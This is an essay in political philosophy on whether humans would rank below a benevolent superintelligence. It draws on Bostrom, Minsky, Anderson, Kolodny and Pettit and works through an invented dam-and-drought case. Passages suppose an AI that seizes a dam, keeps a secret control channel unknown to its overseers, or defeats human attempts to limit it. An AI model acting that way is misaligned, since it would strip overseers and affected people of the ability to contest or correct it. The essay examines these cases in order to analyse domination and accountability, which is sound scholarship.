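# Power, Authority, Esteem and Standing Between Humans and a Benevolent Superintelligence

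## Superintelligence, benevolence and social rank

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial agent that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Much of the writing about such agents concerns the danger that one would destroy or enslave humanity, and how its builders could give it better aims. If they succeed, and the agent reliably wants what is good for humans, people would live beside something far more able than themselves that treats them well. Whether they would also rank below it, and in what sense, is a question for political philosophy, where egalitarians have distinguished several ways one person can stand above another.

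*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community manage intellectual feats that no individual could, but they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". The inclusion of social skills matters for questions of rank because a machine that surpassed people only at physics would leave them ahead in tact, persuasion and political judgement, while a superintelligence would surpass them in those too.

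"Benevolent" here means reliably motivated to promote what is good for humans. A machine that served only its makers would be loyal to them but not benevolent. Bostrom calls benevolence "friendliness" and would make it a superintelligence's top goal. He argues that it would last because an agent judges its options by its current goals, and adopting different ones would usually make the current ones harder to achieve. A friendly superintelligence would therefore have no reason to give up its friendliness. Bostrom confines this argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal, which humans, with their competing drives, may not have. He leaves open how the agent should divide its goodwill, though he thinks every human should get a significant share.

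A benevolent agent might have a lot of control, such as running a country's power stations, or very little, such as only answering letters. It also need not be obedient, since someone who wants what is good for you may refuse what you ask. Bostrom points out that humans are rarely willing slaves, whereas a machine could have service as its highest aim and no wish to rebel. Resentful servants and vain kings are therefore poor guides to how a benevolent superintelligence might behave.

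### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorts these agents by how they work into oracles, genies and sovereigns. *Superintelligence 15*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives his definitions. An oracle only answers questions. Bostrom's example is the pocket calculator, an oracle for arithmetic. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one; a reader commenting on the guide suggests the industrial robot as an example. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that each order has a limited scope, so that the agent can complete it with bounded effort and resources, and that the agent can ask its user questions before and during the task. A sovereign acts on its own judgement towards broad and perhaps distant goals. The same reader's example is an automated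 trading system, which buys and sells all day without asking for approval.

Bostrom's term "sovereign" describes only where an agent's next action comes from, and does not imply that the agent rules people. The guide notes that an AI with an office job and no designs on the world would qualify, and a trading system is a sovereign that gives orders to nobody. The guide also says there is a fine line between a genie and a sovereign. The reader lists the self-driving car as a sovereign, but the passenger orders it to a destination and it works out the rest, which sounds at least as much like a genie.

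Bostrom argues that each type could more or less imitate the others, so all three could ultimately do the same things. They differ in how much of a say humans keep from one step to the next. All three could be benevolent.

### Minsky's pets

The best-known picture of people living under lenient machines comes from a magazine article. Brad Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported for *Life* on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and on what researchers expected to follow it. One of them was Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of the field, who told Darrach that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. (Others in the field asked for fifteen, which was also far too few.)

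Minsky worried about computers that ran an economy or a country's defences. He said people could not simply unplug such a system, because that would be like cutting off the country's food supply. Once the computers had control, humans might never get it back. They would survive only as long as the machines allowed it, and Minsky said that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

He meant this as the best of a bad set of outcomes. But the lucky case, taken at face value, is like the life of a dog with good food, a warm bed and a conscientious vet. Most people would say that the dog ranks below its owner, even though it lacks very little, and would not want to change places with it. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) builds a case against superintelligence on that thought.

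A dog is below its owner in some respects more than others. The owner holds the key to the door, decides when the dog eats, and has trained it to obey commands. But the owner need not hold the dog in contempt, and many owners marvel at what their dog can smell and boast about it to strangers. The dog's interests may also count for a good deal. People cancel holidays over a sick dog, although the dog's preferences rarely settle whether the family moves abroad. Cats show even more clearly that control and command are separate, since hardly anyone commands a cat successfully, yet the owner decides whether it goes out and whether it can ever have kittens.

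So "below" covers several relations, and a pet's life combines some of them. There is no obvious reason why a superintelligence would have to combine them in the same way. Minsky did not treat control as the only issue. In a 1966 passage published in Scientific American, he wrote that the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change human activities and aspirations, whether or not people kept some control of the machines.

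### Equality as a relation

Many theories of equality have trouble explaining what could be wrong with a life in which one has everything one needs, because they focus on what people have. Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) attacked the theory of this kind then dominant among academic egalitarians, which she named luck egalitarianism. In a reply, Richard Arneson (1999), one of the philosophers she had criticised, summarised its aim as removing, as far as possible, the effect on people's lives of bad luck that they did not bring on themselves.

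Anderson thought that actual egalitarian movements had instead opposed societies that ranked human beings by intrinsic worth. In those societies, people at the top could use violence against those beneath them, shut them out of social life, treat them with contempt and force them to obey. On her account, the point of equality is to end such oppression and create a community in which people relate to one another as equals, which is why views of this kind are called relational egalitarianism.

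Older, distributive theories regard two people as equal when they have equal amounts of some good, such as income or opportunities for welfare. Anderson regards them as equal when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles acceptable to the other, and when both take consultation, reciprocation and recognition for granted. Under her view, equals don't have to grovel to be heard or live at the mercy of someone else's will.

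The two approaches differ most clearly where material provision is equal or ample. In *Durable Social Hierarchies*, a later essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Anderson discusses racially segregated schools in the United States, which the Supreme Court declared inherently unequal in *Brown v. Board of Education*. She argues that identical buildings and budgets would not have resolved the complaint, because the purpose of segregation was to mark Black people as untouchable. She also gives examples from work. Some American workers are still fighting for the right to use the toilet during working hours, and taking that right away from their bosses too would not satisfy them. Workers who ask for a voice in their conditions may already have tolerable ones, but they object to living under decisions that nobody has to justify to them.

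Generosity can even contribute to unequal social rank. Anderson compares luck egalitarianism with the Poor Laws, under which people could claim state aid only if they accepted an inferior status. A larger payment on the same terms would still require them to accept that status.

A distributive egalitarian can answer that voice and respect are also goods to be distributed. Anderson partly agrees, since she allows that certain distributions may be part of what makes relations equal. They still disagree about whether distribution or relations are more fundamental, but this matters little for the case of the benevolent superintelligence, because both sides would have to consider more than the supply of food and electricity. The more important disagreement is with those who hold that only welfare matters. On that view, well-kept humans would have no complaint, just as a well-kept pet has none.

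Another difficulty is that Anderson's theory is about people. She bases social equality on the equal moral worth of all competent adults, each of whom can exercise moral responsibility and cooperate with others on principles of justice. It is unclear whether a superintelligence would count as one of these equals. Still, a person subordinate to a superintelligence seems to have the same complaint as a person subordinate to another human. People can also be at the mercy of a drought, but a drought has no will, so it would be silly to demand that it justify itself. It is reasonable to demand this of an agent that deliberates about who gets water, even if that agent is a machine.

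### Ability and rank

Someone can be outclassed without being ranked lower. A patient goes to a surgeon because she knows far more about his heart than he does. He takes her advice and lies unconscious for three hours while she operates, but they are still equals as citizens, with one vote each. She needs his consent before she operates, and he can complain to the hospital or sue afterwards. When her car breaks down, she may bring it to his garage and follow his advice.

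In the SSRC essay, Anderson says that a hierarchy also requires enduring practices in which some people occupy superior positions and treat others as inferiors, and institutions that sustain those practices. The town would have a hierarchy if surgeons had ten votes each, or if patients had to flatter them to get a bed. An unlucky temperament, a lack of some talent or a single arbitrary slight is not enough to create one.

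The principle that superior intelligence gives no one authority over others is old. In a February 1809 letter to Henri Grégoire about the abilities of Black people, Jefferson wrote that their talent, whatever its degree, was no measure of their rights, since Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of anyone's person or property. Jefferson held hundreds of people in slavery over his lifetime. He could state the principle clearly and still own them because law and custom maintained the ranking, regardless of what anyone thought of anyone's talent.

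Anderson writes that a poor card player is not oppressed, and that society can and should arrange itself so that skill at cards does not determine anyone's civic status. Skill at cards is easy to keep separate from the rest of life, but a superintelligence's lead would extend to nearly everything. The comparison with the surgeon weakens here, because she will need a mechanic some day and the superintelligence may never need one. Mutual need does much to stop differences in skill from becoming differences in rank. Its absence would not automatically produce a hierarchy, since Anderson's equal moral worth never required equal virtue or talent. But keeping ability and rank apart would then depend more on laws and habits.

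### A river basin in drought

These ideas can be applied to an invented case in which a river basin is in its third year of drought. A dam stands at the head of the valley, and just below it a canal carries water to a farming district. The rest flows down the river to a city, where people drink it. The dam's turbines supply most of the electricity for both the district and the city.

Suppose a dam serves a farming district and a city, and water that enters the irrigation canal never reaches the city. Farmers want water released in the growing season, while the city most needs hydropower on winter evenings, when a release doesn't help crops. The reservoir is too low to satisfy everyone. An elected council with members from the city and the district is responsible for the dam, and it can call on a benevolent superintelligence that understands the river better than any hydrologist. Suppose too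 that nobody will go thirsty, and that farmers who lose a crop are fairly compensated, so nobody is ruined. If anything is still wrong, it is in how people and the superintelligence stand in relation to one another.

The council could use the superintelligence as an oracle. The council would ask how much water it must hold back in April to keep the city's taps running in October, and vote after hearing the answer. Human engineers would then open or close the gates.

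The council could instead use a genie, a superintelligence that carries out an order and then waits for the next one. The council orders it to keep the reservoir above a certain level and to divide the rest of the water by acreage. The genie operates the gates and turbines itself and checks whether the order is meant to cover the hospital's supply.

As a sovereign, the superintelligence would decide from day to day which fields get water and which streets lose power, and it would tell farmers which land to leave unplanted. The council could give it this role gradually, since an order as broad as "do what is best for the basin" effectively turns a genie into a sovereign. Its motives and knowledge are the same in all three versions.

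Now take one farmer in the district, and suppose the superintelligence concludes, correctly, that her lower fields should lie fallow this year. Anderson and the philosopher Niko Kolodny have each drawn up typologies of hierarchy, and in their spirit one can ask four separate things about her position:

- Who can control whom? The superintelligence may be able to shut her canal gate, and she or the council may or may not be able to stop it.
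- Who may command whom? She might be free to weigh the conclusion as advice, or she might have to follow it because the superintelligence issued it.
- Who looks down on whom? The superintelligence, or her neighbours, or the farmer herself, might come to hold human judgement about land and water in contempt.
- Whose interests count? Her harvest, and her wish to go on farming in her own way, will have some weight in the plan beside the city's lights, and it may be more or less than they deserve.

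## How philosophers divide social hierarchy

The four questions about the farmer draw on two typologies, neither of which has four categories. Anderson treats control and command as one kind of hierarchy. Kolodny separates them, but he groups contempt for people with neglect of their interests. These distinctions matter because a superintelligence might control people without giving them orders, or admire them and still give their wishes little weight.

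### Anderson's three types

In her chapter "Equality" (*Oxford Handbook of Political Philosophy*, 2012), Anderson defines social hierarchies as "durable group inequalities that are systematically sustained by laws, norms, or habits." emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019), a blog post on the chapter, summarises her three types. In hierarchies of command, the people at the bottom must obey orders without question and need permission to use their liberty. In hierarchies of esteem, they face disdain, ridicule, humiliation and sometimes violence. In hierarchies of standing, those who make and enforce the laws give great weight to the interests and voices of the superior class and little or none to those of the inferior class.

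A medieval English serf was usually at the bottom of all three hierarchies. He worked the lord's fields when told to, the word for his rank, "villein", became "villain", and he generally had to bring his disputes to the lord's own court.

Anderson has changed her name for the first type more than once. In a 2017 passage that van Wietmarschen quotes in *What is social hierarchy?* (2021), she calls it authority. In the SSRC essay she calls it power, and Anderson (2024), in *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society*, keeps that name and spells out what it covers. In these lectures, superiors in a hierarchy of power dominate inferiors, and they do so in at least three ways:

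- They command inferiors to perform acts of service, as a master commands a servant.
- They limit what inferiors may do outside any such service. Anderson's example is homelessness. Property owners, police officers, shelter staff and other officials each close off some place to sleep, wash or use a toilet, and together they leave homeless people with almost nowhere to go, though none of them is anyone's master.
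- They harm inferiors without having to answer for it, as lynch mobs did in the United States.

All three involve arbitrary power, which Anderson defines as power unaccountable to the people subject to it. A planning officer who refuses a permit, gives reasons and can be overruled on appeal has power over the applicant but doesn't dominate him in this sense.

Her account of esteem also became more detailed. Hierarchies of esteem (which the SSRC essay calls hierarchies of "status") consist of feelings of exaltation for one group and contempt for another, sustained by myths and stereotypes. The contempt varies with the stereotype. People laugh at groups stereotyped as incompetent and treat them like children, while they distrust and hate groups stereotyped as cold or malicious.

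Anderson's definition of standing has changed the most. Pink Scare's *Equality, Hierarchy and Political Organization* (2011), an anonymous socialist blog post, quotes an earlier text in which she defined it by rights. Those at the top had privileges, and those below had fewer rights and an "inferior forum" for their claims, as a serf did in the lord's court. In the 2024 lectures, standing is the weight people give to someone's interests and welfare, whether or not the law mentions it. A police officer who lets a banker off with a warning but fines a cleaner for the same offence gives the two different standing, even if both have identical rights.

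Hierarchies are conventionally divided into power, esteem and wealth, but Anderson replaces wealth with standing and explains why in a note. Money often gets a person's interests taken seriously, since shops and officials try harder for the rich, but power does too. She cites Adam Smith's observation that people are eager to serve their superiors even without orders or hope of reward. She also wanted each type of hierarchy to name a way people relate to one another. Wealth is only something a person has, and in a revolution it may even make its owner a target.

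This substitution helps with a superintelligence, which might own nothing. Ranking it by wealth would place it among the destitute and reveal very little about whose interests anyone was serving.

### A wife under coverture

According to Anderson, the same groups usually rank highest in all three kinds of hierarchy, and one kind often contributes to another. But a person can rank high in one and low in another. Her example in the SSRC essay is coverture, the old English and American legal doctrine that merged a married woman's legal identity with her husband's. A woman who married into wealth could be held in higher esteem than workers and still be powerless in relation to her husband.

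This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the wife outranks the workers in esteem but her husband has power over her, and we don't know whether he thought well of her. The important question for a superintelligence is whether an agent with power over people can also hold them in high esteem. To answer it, we need cases where both hierarchies are between the same two parties.

Anderson comes closer when she mentions minorities who succeeded in business or the professions, such as Jews in Germany before the Second World War and ethnic Chinese people in Indonesia and the Philippines. Their neighbours stigmatised them, yet they had economic power and good standing in the market. A man could despise the shopkeeper he relied on for credit, even though the shopkeeper had economic power over him. This power did not, however, protect German Jews from the state.

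She also points out that esteem is hard to buy. A newly rich man can pay for elite schools and an accent coach, but he still has to master the lessons, and the cultured rich may keep looking down on him even though shopkeepers are eager to serve him.

### Kolodny's power, authority and regard

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny holds that hierarchy consists in inequalities of power, authority and regard, according to Wilson's (2024) review, which has the same title as the book. Regard is the favourable treatment someone gets from others, such as "respect, courtesy, and a willingness to serve interests."

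Power and authority often go together, but either can exist without the other. A burglar with a knife has power over a householder but no authority, because she hands over the silver to avoid being stabbed, not because she thinks she ought to obey him. A retired headmistress may still have authority over former pupils in their fifties, who obey her instantly even though she can no longer punish them.

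Kolodny also distinguishes two ways of having more power. One person can have power over another, as a master does over a slave, or can have more power over third parties than the other person does. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, illustrates the second with a society where drivers sometimes pick up hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, stop only for white ones. A driver who passes a Black hitchhiker doesn't interfere with the hitchhiker's choices, but white people are still empowered in a way that Black people are not. Similarly, a low-caste person may have no individual master, yet every member of the higher castes outranks him. In the river basin, a superintelligence that never touched the farmer's own gate could still have far more power than she has over the mill that buys her grain and the neighbours who share her canal.

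Kolodny uses regard to explain forms of hierarchy that don't depend on differences in power or authority. He imagines a law with harsher and more condemnatory penalties for assaulting white people than for assaulting Black people. Even if both penalties deterred equally well, so that nobody was safer or more powerful than anyone else, the law would still be objectionable because it ranks white people above Black people. This is one reason he thinks hierarchy covers more than the exposure to interference that republican theorists call domination.

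Kolodny doesn't object to every asymmetry. Icardi notes in *Relations of Inferiority* that a pupil may be her teacher's inferior in some respects without having a complaint. Kolodny uses the term "tempering factors" for the features that make such relations acceptable. It helps if the inequality is brief or covers only a narrow range of matters, if people can leave easily, or if the parties meet as equals in another recognised relationship. A teacher and an adult pupil, for example, may also be fellow voters.

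The state is hard to leave and has broad power. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, lists the further factors Kolodny relies on in this case. Impersonal reasons must justify the arrangement, officials must have no more discretion than those reasons support, and those subject to the power must have an equal opportunity to influence it. Sharp doubts that equal influence achieves much by itself. A million people in bondage who elected their next master would each have an equal vote and still be in bondage. He thinks Kolodny can reply that the factors work only in combination.

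### Fitting the schemes together

Together, Anderson's and Kolodny's distinctions divide hierarchy into four kinds: power, authority, esteem and standing. Van Wietmarschen surveyed lists from philosophy and social science and found a slightly different four that recur: dominance, authority, prestige and honour. By honour he means a system in which people must show respect and deference to the dignity of a position.

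| Kind of hierarchy | Anderson in 2012 | Anderson in 2024 | Kolodny | Recurring items in van Wietmarschen's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power: who can control whom | Command, which includes arbitrary control | Power: limits on liberty, infliction of harm | Power | Dominance |
| Authority: who may command whom | Command | Power: commands to service | Authority | Authority |
| Esteem: who looks down on whom | Esteem | Esteem | Regard: respect, courtesy | Prestige, honour |
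| Standing: whose interests count | Standing | Standing | Regard: willingness to serve interests | No separate item |

The categories don't match exactly. Courtesy belongs only partly to esteem, because it is a way of behaving and can hide a low opinion. Kolodny's list in a 2014 article had "consideration" where the book has "regard", and consideration was closer to standing without esteem.

Anderson's word "power" is easy to misread because it covers both control and command. Among humans this rarely causes trouble, since rulers mostly control people by telling them what to do. But a machine that runs a dam can close a gate and keep a farmer's field dry whatever she decides, without telling her to do anything. Conversely, a machine without access to any gate might issue instructions that the whole valley followed. Calling both "power" makes it hard to ask whether getting rid of one would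 get rid of the other.

Anderson's "power" is also narrower than Kolodny's in one respect, because she defines it as unaccountable. If the farmer and her neighbours could hold the machine to account for how it ran the gates, there would be no hierarchy of power in Anderson's sense. Kolodny would still see an asymmetry of power and would ask whether accountability and other factors had tempered it enough, though the two may well reach the same verdict.

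Anderson uses "standing" for the consideration that someone actually gets. Philosophers often use "moral standing" for the consideration that someone deserves, but "moral status" is the better term for that. An enslaved person had the same moral status as the slaveholder but almost no standing with the courts. A king's favourite spaniel might have had better standing in the royal household than the kitchen maids, but this would not mean that it had higher moral status.

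van Wietmarschen (2023), in *Stratified social norms*, gives a reason to keep social equality apart from moral equality. Nearly everyone accepts that all persons have equal moral worth, and that this limits how we may treat each other. If relational egalitarianism only told us to respect those limits, hardly anybody would disagree with it. It becomes a distinctive view when it concerns a social fact, namely how people actually rank one another.

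With a superintelligence, the confusion could arise from either of two claims: that such a mind would deserve more consideration than a human, or that it would deserve none because it felt nothing. The farmer would have to look at the plan for the basin to learn how much weight it gives to her harvest, because she could not infer that from either claim.

### What makes one position higher than another

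A list of the kinds of hierarchy does not show what they have in common. Suppose we have described every position in a group, and everything that people in each position do and feel towards the others, without using words like "above" or "superior". Van Wietmarschen asks what else must be true for one position to be higher than another.

Van Wietmarschen's answer starts with social norms. Following the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, he defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow as long as they believe that most others follow it and that most others think they ought to. His example is the rule against looking at other passengers on the London Underground. He would happily watch people if everybody else did. He adds that norms can require attitudes as well as behaviour, as when mourners must feel grief and not merely wear black.

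Colleagues with different jobs follow different norms but can still be equals, so different norms alone don't make a hierarchy. He therefore adds that one position is above another when acting and feeling as the norms require means valuing the people in it more. In Poona under the Peshwas, caste rules required Dalits to carry a broom at the waist to sweep away their footprints, so that no Hindu would step where they had walked. Anyone who followed that rule treated one group as worth less than another.

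Under this definition, a ranking can exist even if people don't believe in it. They might flatter a bad tennis player because everyone expects it. A ranking can also persist despite personal affection. A surgeon may love her husband, a nurse at her hospital, more than any other colleague, but the hospital's norms can still call for her to overrule him at work and for her time to be treated as worth more than his.

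The definition easily covers prestige, but authority is harder to fit, because a private who obeys a sergeant may not admire him. Van Wietmarschen replies that accepting someone's authority is a way of valuing him, as someone whose reasoning can settle what others do. If this is right, people who obey a superintelligence rank it above themselves as a reasoner. That doesn't mean anyone despises the people who obey, since valuing one reasoner more doesn't require contempt for another.

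Everyone who lives under the norms does the valuing, including those at the bottom, so people could also create a hierarchy that the superintelligence never asked for, though van Wietmarschen doesn't draw this consequence. This would happen if people in the valley came to expect one another to drop their own plans whenever the superintelligence made a suggestion, and frowned on anyone who questioned the suggestion. The superintelligence might still think very highly of them. Its benevolence could lead it to discourage such habits, but it couldn't simply decide that they didn't exist.

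Van Wietmarschen thinks his account improves on lists like Anderson's and Kolodny's because it gives one test for all hierarchies. One of his examples is the Indian varna system as the anthropologist Louis Dumont described it, in which Brahmins had higher spiritual status and Kshatriyas had temporal power. If either inequality were enough for a hierarchy, Brahmins would be both above and below Kshatriyas. Van Wietmarschen would instead look at everything the norms required and ask whom people valued more overall.

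Sharp has a related doubt about Kolodny. He asks why less courteous treatment and subjection to someone's power should belong to the same category, and why the same factors could excuse both. In *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Valliere (2025) agrees with van Wietmarschen that norms and values are central, but he finds it odd to treat Kolodny's account as a mere list, because he thinks the account is plainly about power.

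When we ask what a superintelligence would do to human rank, the contradiction about the Brahmins is a problem only if we insist on one overall ranking, since a group can be above another in one way and below it in another. The case is better evidence than coverture that the kinds of hierarchy can separate, because one side of the relationship had higher esteem and the other had greater power.

### Power that nobody recognises

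van Wietmarschen's account and Kolodny's differ more seriously over power that no norm supports. van Wietmarschen discusses the medieval raid, in which armoured knights rode through another lord's land, burned the crops and attacked the peasants. The peasants ranked below their own lord, to whom they owed deference. They owed the strange knight nothing, and in van Wietmarschen's view they did not rank below him. He was simply someone who could kill them. By contrast, Kolodny defines hierarchy, in Sharp's summary, by untempered disparities in power, authority and regard. That definition doesn't mention norms or recognition, so power that nobody recognises would seem to count.

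van Wietmarschen's main argument is that hierarchies would otherwise be everywhere. He has less power than the president of Chile and more than a factory worker in Japan, and it would be strange to say that the three of them form a hierarchy. He also argues that many of the inequalities we want to call hierarchies do have norms behind them. Kolodny can answer the point about Chile in his own way, since his tempering factors let him dismiss slight or remote inequalities without denying that they exist.

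Suppose the superintelligence could shut the farmer's gate through a maintenance channel that neither she nor anyone on the council knows about, but never does. By Kolodny's definition she would seem to rank below it already, unless something tempered the inequality. On van Wietmarschen's view there is no hierarchy yet, because nobody's expectations have changed. He could still object to the channel on other grounds, perhaps that it is dangerous.

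Kolodny's definition seems to work better for a superintelligence. If norms were essential to hierarchy, people could end their subordination to an immensely powerful machine by agreeing not to treat it as special, even if it kept all its power. That seems too easy, since a prisoner does not end his captivity by refusing to call the guard "sir". But van Wietmarschen is right that habits of deference are something additional, and that people can have them towards an agent with very little power.

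### Which hierarchies an egalitarian may accept

Few egalitarians want to abolish every inequality of rank. Van Wietmarschen says it would be astounding if all unequal relationships were objectionable, given how many kinds there are and how many purposes they serve. He wants egalitarians to judge each type separately.

A common liberal view allows hierarchies of esteem whose only consequence is praise for qualities that people value. It also allows positions with higher status and better rewards, provided they serve a justified social purpose and everyone has a genuinely equal opportunity to obtain them. It objects to hierarchies between groups. These seem to be pervasive in societies that produce more than they need to survive, and some argue that nobody can eliminate them. A practical egalitarian might therefore start with those that do the most damage or are easiest to change.

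Anderson draws similar lines. In the earlier text that Pink Scare discusses, she allows some commands where many people have to coordinate, so long as everyone takes part in making the rules that govern them. Following her, Pink Scare considers it reasonable to oppose hierarchies of standing absolutely but to be more selective about the others, since only one cyclist can win a race, for example. According to emptywheel, the 2012 chapter says that egalitarians want a basic level of esteem for everyone and equal access to further esteem.

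In a note to the 2024 lectures, Anderson also separates social hierarchy from organisational hierarchy, the ranking of offices within a firm, school or government agency. Even large workers' cooperatives usually have one. Organisational hierarchies are often oppressive and can help to build social hierarchies, but she thinks egalitarians have many tools for preventing this. A superintelligence that managed the dam and reported to the council would hold a place in an organisation, but that would not in itself make it the social superior of everyone in the valley.

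The liberal view has difficulty with equal opportunity. The council could open the job of dam manager to all applicants, judge them purely on skill, and appoint a superintelligence every time. The competition would be formally fair, but no human could win it.

### Would it be a social hierarchy?

Anderson defines social hierarchy as a durable inequality between groups that depends on laws, norms or habits. She had relations among humans in mind, but we can check how far a relation between humans and a superintelligence would fit her definition.

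Her examples of groups include classes, castes, religions and genders, and she says the list is open. Humans could certainly be one such group. The other group might have only one member, which is unusual but not absurd, since absolute monarchs were also few. The reason people are subordinate matters more. If the farmer must defer about her fields because she knows little hydrology, she might get out of that position by studying. If she must defer because she is human, her position is like that of someone born into a caste. The open competition for dam manager starts as subordination based on knowledge but works like subordination based on birth.

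How long the inequality lasts depends partly on the terms, since the council could appoint a superintelligence for one season and then let the appointment lapse. But there is a reason to expect such an inequality to last longer than most. Anderson observes that in societies that honour individual achievement and insist on equal political power, differences in esteem are hard to turn into a hierarchy that passes down the generations. One reason is that talent is scattered unpredictably, so a chess champion's daughter may be hopeless at chess. A superintelligence would not need an heir to keep its advantage, and it would be just as far ahead of the farmer's grandchildren.

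The third mark can, oddly, make a hostile takeover look less like a social hierarchy than a lawful appointment does. A superintelligence with a statutory role, whose instructions people followed out of respect for the law, would clearly have the support of institutions. One that seized the dam and held it against everyone's will would at first have none. The takeover would be worse, and it would probably become a hierarchy before long, since people who live under an irresistible power tend to adapt their habits to it. In any case, the SSRC essay would count arbitrary limits on people's options as inequality of power once the practice endured.

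Most ways of putting a superintelligence in charge of something important for a long time would therefore meet or nearly meet Anderson's definition.

Even then, Kolodny's objection to hierarchy might not apply. In his theory, as Sharp explains, only a natural person can have a claim against inferiority, and the claim is against ranking below another natural person. The complaint against the state is a case of this because the state is ultimately made up of other people. Kolodny also writes that only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority and superiority to each other. He was contrasting them with collectives and artificial persons, and a superintelligence doesn't clearly belong on either side of that contrast. It is artificial, but it isn't made up of human officials as a state is. Read strictly, his theory gives the farmer a complaint against any humans who use the machine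 to rule her, but not against the machine itself. His three headings could still describe her position, since the machine might have more power, authority and regard than she has. Someone who thinks that this is objectionable in itself needs an argument that Kolodny has not supplied.

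## The power a benevolent superintelligence would hold

One can argue from republican political theory that the farmer has a complaint against the machine itself. The name refers to a tradition from ancient Rome, where a slave counted as unfree because he depended on his master's will, however much latitude the master gave him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its modern defenders set out to correct Isaiah Berlin's theory that liberty is the absence of interference. They hold that someone is unfree if another agent could interfere with her choices at will, even if it never does.

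Power is a capacity, so someone can have it without using it. A landlord with a spare key can enter his tenant's flat, even if he is scrupulous and fond of the tenant. His good character makes him unlikely to use the key, but he still has it. Similarly, a superintelligence's benevolence affects how it would use its power, not how much it has.

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) lists three ways to exercise power over someone: directly affecting how well their life goes, changing their options, and influencing their beliefs and desires. A superintelligence at the dam could flood the farmer's barn, close her canal gate, or persuade her that barley is no longer worth growing. Lazar measures power by its degree (how much it can do to a person), scope (how much of that person's life it reaches) and concentration (how many people one agent has power over).

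On his account, a machine itself holds power, roughly, if it can substantially affect someone, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. It need not be conscious. If its operators effectively control it, they hold the power and the machine is their tool. A sovereign would therefore have power of its own, while a genie at the dam would be mostly the council's tool, provided the council understood what the genie was doing and could countermand it.

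### Pettit's definition of domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to work out the modern republican view. Sparrow quotes his 1997 definition, under which one agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- It has the capacity to interfere. The superintelligence could close the farmer's gate.
- It can interfere on an arbitrary basis. Whether the gate closes depends on the superintelligence's own judgement, and nothing forces that judgement to follow her interests as she sees them.
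- The interference would affect choices that the other agent is in a position to make. With water in the canal, she can choose between barley, maize and an empty field.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that "arbitrary" means something like "unchecked", though the word suggests whim. A decision to close the gate could rest on flawless hydrology and still be arbitrary in this sense. Pettit put it more clearly in 1996, writing that the dominating agent can interfere "with impunity and at will" (quoted in the preprint *Digital Domination*, 2025).

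Pettit defines interference broadly. An agent interferes with a choice if it removes an option, replaces it with a less attractive one, misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. In his example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets him say what he likes at election time, so the worker has latitude, but only with the employer's permission.

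Kindness doesn't change this. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) discusses slaveholders in the American South and husbands in nineteenth-century Britain and America, some of whom were kindly. A kind husband's wife was better off than a cruel one's, but she too could do as she liked only while he remained well disposed.

Republicans demand protection against only some kinds of interference. Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs, moving house and getting access to material resources. The farmer's control of her fields would probably qualify. If a superintelligence could change only the colour of the street lamps, any domination would be too minor to worry about.

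An agent can dominate a person who doesn't know about its power, but the agent itself must know. The superintelligence could shut the farmer's gate through the secret maintenance channel. If it knows this and nothing checks its use of the channel, it already dominates her, even though nobody's expectations or feelings have changed.

### Sparrow and the kind owner

Sparrow applies Pettit's definition to Minsky's pets. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house freely, but the dog can do so only as long as the owner allows it, and Sparrow regards it as enslaved. People who lived well because a superintelligence wished them well would be in the same position.

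Sparrow argues that a friendly AI, like a benevolent dictator, would hold arbitrary power even if it interfered only when this served our interests. For power not to be arbitrary, something has to force it to track people's interests, and for Pettit this means that people can effectively contest decisions they disagree with. Sparrow says that power must be "hostage to reason". By this he means that a government must give reasons its citizens accept, and that if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it.

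A benevolent superintelligence could easily ask people in the valley what they wanted, listen to every speech in the town hall, and do only what they decided. Sparrow concedes that this argument has some merit. But writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat human attempts to limit its power. If so, people could not force it to keep listening to them or carrying out their decisions.

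Sparrow concludes that people would be free only if the agent could not act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. A guarantee that it would never turn against people would not be enough, because it could still do so if it wanted to.

He adds Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without reason to fear or defer to the other's power. An AI is unlikely to have eyes, and looking into its cameras would not reassure people. They would have an incentive to pander to it, as cats and dogs do to us, and would find it harder to make plans while wondering how it might react. A brave farmer might not fear the AI, but that wouldn't make her free, because the test is whether she has reason to fear it.

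Sparrow thinks that work on making AI friendly is therefore a distraction, and that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider AI research altogether. His argument is persuasive if nobody can restrain a superintelligence. But he takes that assumption from the literature he is criticising and says little to support it. If people could limit a superintelligence to tasks such as answering letters, much of his argument would no longer apply.

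### Kolodny's objection

Kolodny thinks that republicans have misidentified what people object to. As Wilson explains the argument, others inevitably have the power to interfere with us, perhaps individually and certainly when several act together, so a complaint against that power might be impossible to satisfy. Kolodny concludes that the real complaint is about subordination, or ranking below someone. In his replies to critics, he calls worries about domination "an unstable amalgam" of this complaint and a concern with being insulated from invasion.

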